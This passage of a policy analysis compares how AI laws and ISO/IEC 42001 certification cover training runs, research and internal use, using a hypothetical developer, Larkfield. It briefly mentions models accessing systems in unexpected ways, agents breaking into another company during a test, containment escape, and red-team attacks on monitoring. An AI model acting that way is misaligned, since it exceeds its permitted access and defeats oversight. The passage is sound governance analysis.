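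Under Recital 97, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Larkfield could rely on this for a small trial of its coding agent. If the agent later wrote most of the code behind the assistant, Larkfield would struggle to argue that this use was not essential. A recital helps courts interpret an act but doesn't create a duty, so this boundary is less firm than the ones in the articles.

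Once a model with systemic risk is on the market, Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires its provider to assess risks from the model's development as well as its use. Following the EU's code of practice is one way to show compliance.

| Law | Training run | Capability research | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Starting to train a model that will exceed 10²⁶ operations | No trigger of its own | Deciding to use a model extensively; then a summary every three months |
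| New York RAISE Act | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starting to train a frontier model | No trigger of its own | Qualifying as a large frontier developer; then a yearly audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Passing 10²⁵ operations, or knowing that the model will | Excluded before release, except for real-world testing | Use that is essential to a product or service, or affects people's rights |

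Larkfield's planned 90-day run illustrates the difference between the thresholds. If each of its 20,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, together they perform about 6.9 × 10²³ a day. The run would then pass the EU threshold on day 15 and end at about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Because Larkfield can calculate this before the run starts, the two weeks for notifying the Commission could begin before day 1 if it means to sell the model in Europe.

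The same run does not reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations by itself. But if Larkfield also plans enough reinforcement learning to take the total past that threshold, it becomes a frontier developer on the first day of pretraining.

A law aimed more specifically at internal use may follow. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress to bar developers from using their latest models to train future ones for 60 to 90 days. Whether such a law applied to Larkfield's internal agents would depend largely on what they were working on.

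### A limit on exclusions in ISO/IEC 42001

SC 42, the committee that wrote the standard, could add a sentence to clause 4.3 such as "The scope shall include all activities under the organization's control that can significantly affect the risks from its AI systems, whether or not it releases them." This would resemble the ISO 45001 rule for health and safety. If the organization were the whole of Larkfield, Larkfield could no longer certify only its API and assistant.

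Larkfield could try to avoid the rule by defining the organization as its product division. SC 42 can't easily change the standard's definition of "organization", because it is in the text that ISO's management system standards share. But SC 42 could add a second sentence requiring a division to include any team in the same company that trains or modifies the division's models.

Every certificate holder would bear the cost, including a hospital that only wants to certify its scheduling tool, and some companies might give up their certificates. At Larkfield, the rule would add 400 people to an audit that could otherwise cover 80. SC 42 could limit the rule to organizations that train general-purpose models, but it would then have to choose a threshold and keep it up to date.

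The European adoption in 2026 did not change clause 4.3. ISO normally reviews a standard within five years, which for ISO/IEC 42001 means by the end of 2028. By then, developers in Illinois should be going through their first yearly audits.

### A line on the certificate

A certificate could state whether it covers training, research and internal use. SC 42 could add this statement to the certificate template in ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for firms that certify AI management systems, and make that part of the template binding. Accreditation bodies could also require the statement. A certification body such as Schellman could start including it without waiting for either.

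If Larkfield certified only its product team, the certificate might read:

> The scope covers providing the Larkfield API and the Larkfield assistant to customers. It does not cover model training, capability research and testing, or internal use of models.

Larkfield's managers would dislike publishing that, and some might decide to widen the scope. Even if they didn't, a customer could quickly see what she would otherwise have to ask Larkfield or its certification body.

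This would cost very little, since the auditor already knows the scope. Partial coverage would be harder to describe. If the management system covers training for commercial models but not for research models, "covered" alone would mislead readers, and the certificate would need another sentence. A company that trains no models could write "not applicable". The statement would not by itself make training safer, but of the four options it gives outsiders the most information for its cost.

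### Customers and regulators that ask for a wider scope

A large customer could make a wider scope a condition of its contract. For example, a bank worried about theft might require Larkfield's certificate to cover the team that stores unreleased weights.

Few customers have the power or the motive to do this, and they can't easily judge an experiment on a model they will never use. Governments have more reason to ask, as buyers and as regulators. They could require a certificate with a stated scope, but a badly chosen requirement might make every developer pay for an audit that duplicates the one in Illinois.

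The Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 that it will legislate for security controls "across all stages of development and deployment" and for independent evaluations of frontier models, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not published a draft law, so it could still write its own rules, refer to an existing standard or combine the two.

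The US government is relying on voluntary commitments. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that six companies that had signed its AI accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year "to monitor model safety". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that they committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These controls are meant to stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways, as happened in the tests and training runs of 2026. The White House statement does not set out what the auditor will cover. Asking for the audit to include tests and training runs would probably achieve more than any change to a certificate.

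### The developer's own controls

Larkfield can add its own controls under clause 6.1.3 without anyone's permission, and could start next week with any team already in scope.

Larkfield could copy the rules from its California framework into its statement of applicability. The state could then enforce the published rules, and an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could ask each year for records showing that the company had followed them. The California law also makes the rules slightly harder to weaken, because a large developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under ISO/IEC 42001, Larkfield's managers can change a control without telling the public.

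The main drawback is delay. Misplaced caution is also possible, because Larkfield's lawyers may advise the company to promise less if every promise can lead to an audit finding and a legal penalty.

### The case for dedicated frontier audits

There is a good case that all four changes would improve an audit that examines the organization when it should examine the model. ISO/IEC writes that an organization that conforms to the standard can generate evidence of its "responsibility and accountability" for its role with AI systems. Someone worried about a training run wants to know what the model can do, whether it can escape and who could steal it.

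A wider certification scope wouldn't give the auditor the access or skills to test a model's containment. A surveillance audit of the whole management system may take only a few days, whereas a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems.

The most serious problem is false assurance. Suppose Larkfield certifies everything, and the new line on its certificate lists all three activities as covered. A month later, its agents break into another company during a test. The bank that read the certificate had become more confident but no safer. With the narrow certificate, it might have asked about testing. A legislature could make the same mistake on a larger scale if it accepted certification in place of a technical audit.

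An audit designed for frontier AI can start from the dangerous activity and use methods that suit it. Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Evaluators with that access could test a checkpoint during a training run instead of reading about it afterwards.

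The Illinois audit will also measure a company against a framework the company wrote, and it does not apply to developers with revenue of $500 million or less. A small developer that trains a capable model may have no outside check except ISO/IEC 42001. Evaluators also need logs, test results and approval records, which a company with a good management system is more likely to have.

A dedicated audit is clearly better for deciding whether a training run or an internal agent is safe enough to continue. Widening the scope of ISO/IEC 42001 certification is still worthwhile for a company that already pays for it, provided the certificate makes clear that the auditors examined the management system and did not test the models.

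### The standards body that three developers are planning

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for AI. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had proposed in July that the United States create an organization to test the most powerful systems before release. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) identifies the template as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, partly for the computing power needed for large-scale tests.

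Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

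*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) gives the fullest account of the proposed body's planned work. The body would support outside testing before deployment, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments, and approve independent auditors. As of September, the working group had not decided whether the body would test models itself or how it would divide that work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

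None of these accounts mentions training runs, research models or internal use as a separate part of the remit. Testing before deployment would cover a commercial model in its last months of development, but would not obviously cover an internal research model like the one in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never meant to release. The incident rules could cover all three activities if the body defined an incident by what a model did rather than by who was using it. The work on voluntary commitments could go further, because some developers' policies already set conditions for training and internal deployment.

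The body's role in approving auditors may matter most for Larkfield. If the body required auditors to know how to test a model and its containment, Larkfield could hire from its list of approved auditors for the Illinois audit, and a certification body could use the same people as technical experts.

Whether Larkfield would have to join is unclear. 李 reports that the body would set benchmarks to decide which models need evaluation, and that the first round would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models. Stan notes that the body's enforcement powers are also undefined. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He objects to who writes the rules, and his objection would be stronger if the three founders also decided which of their own internal activities the rules covered.
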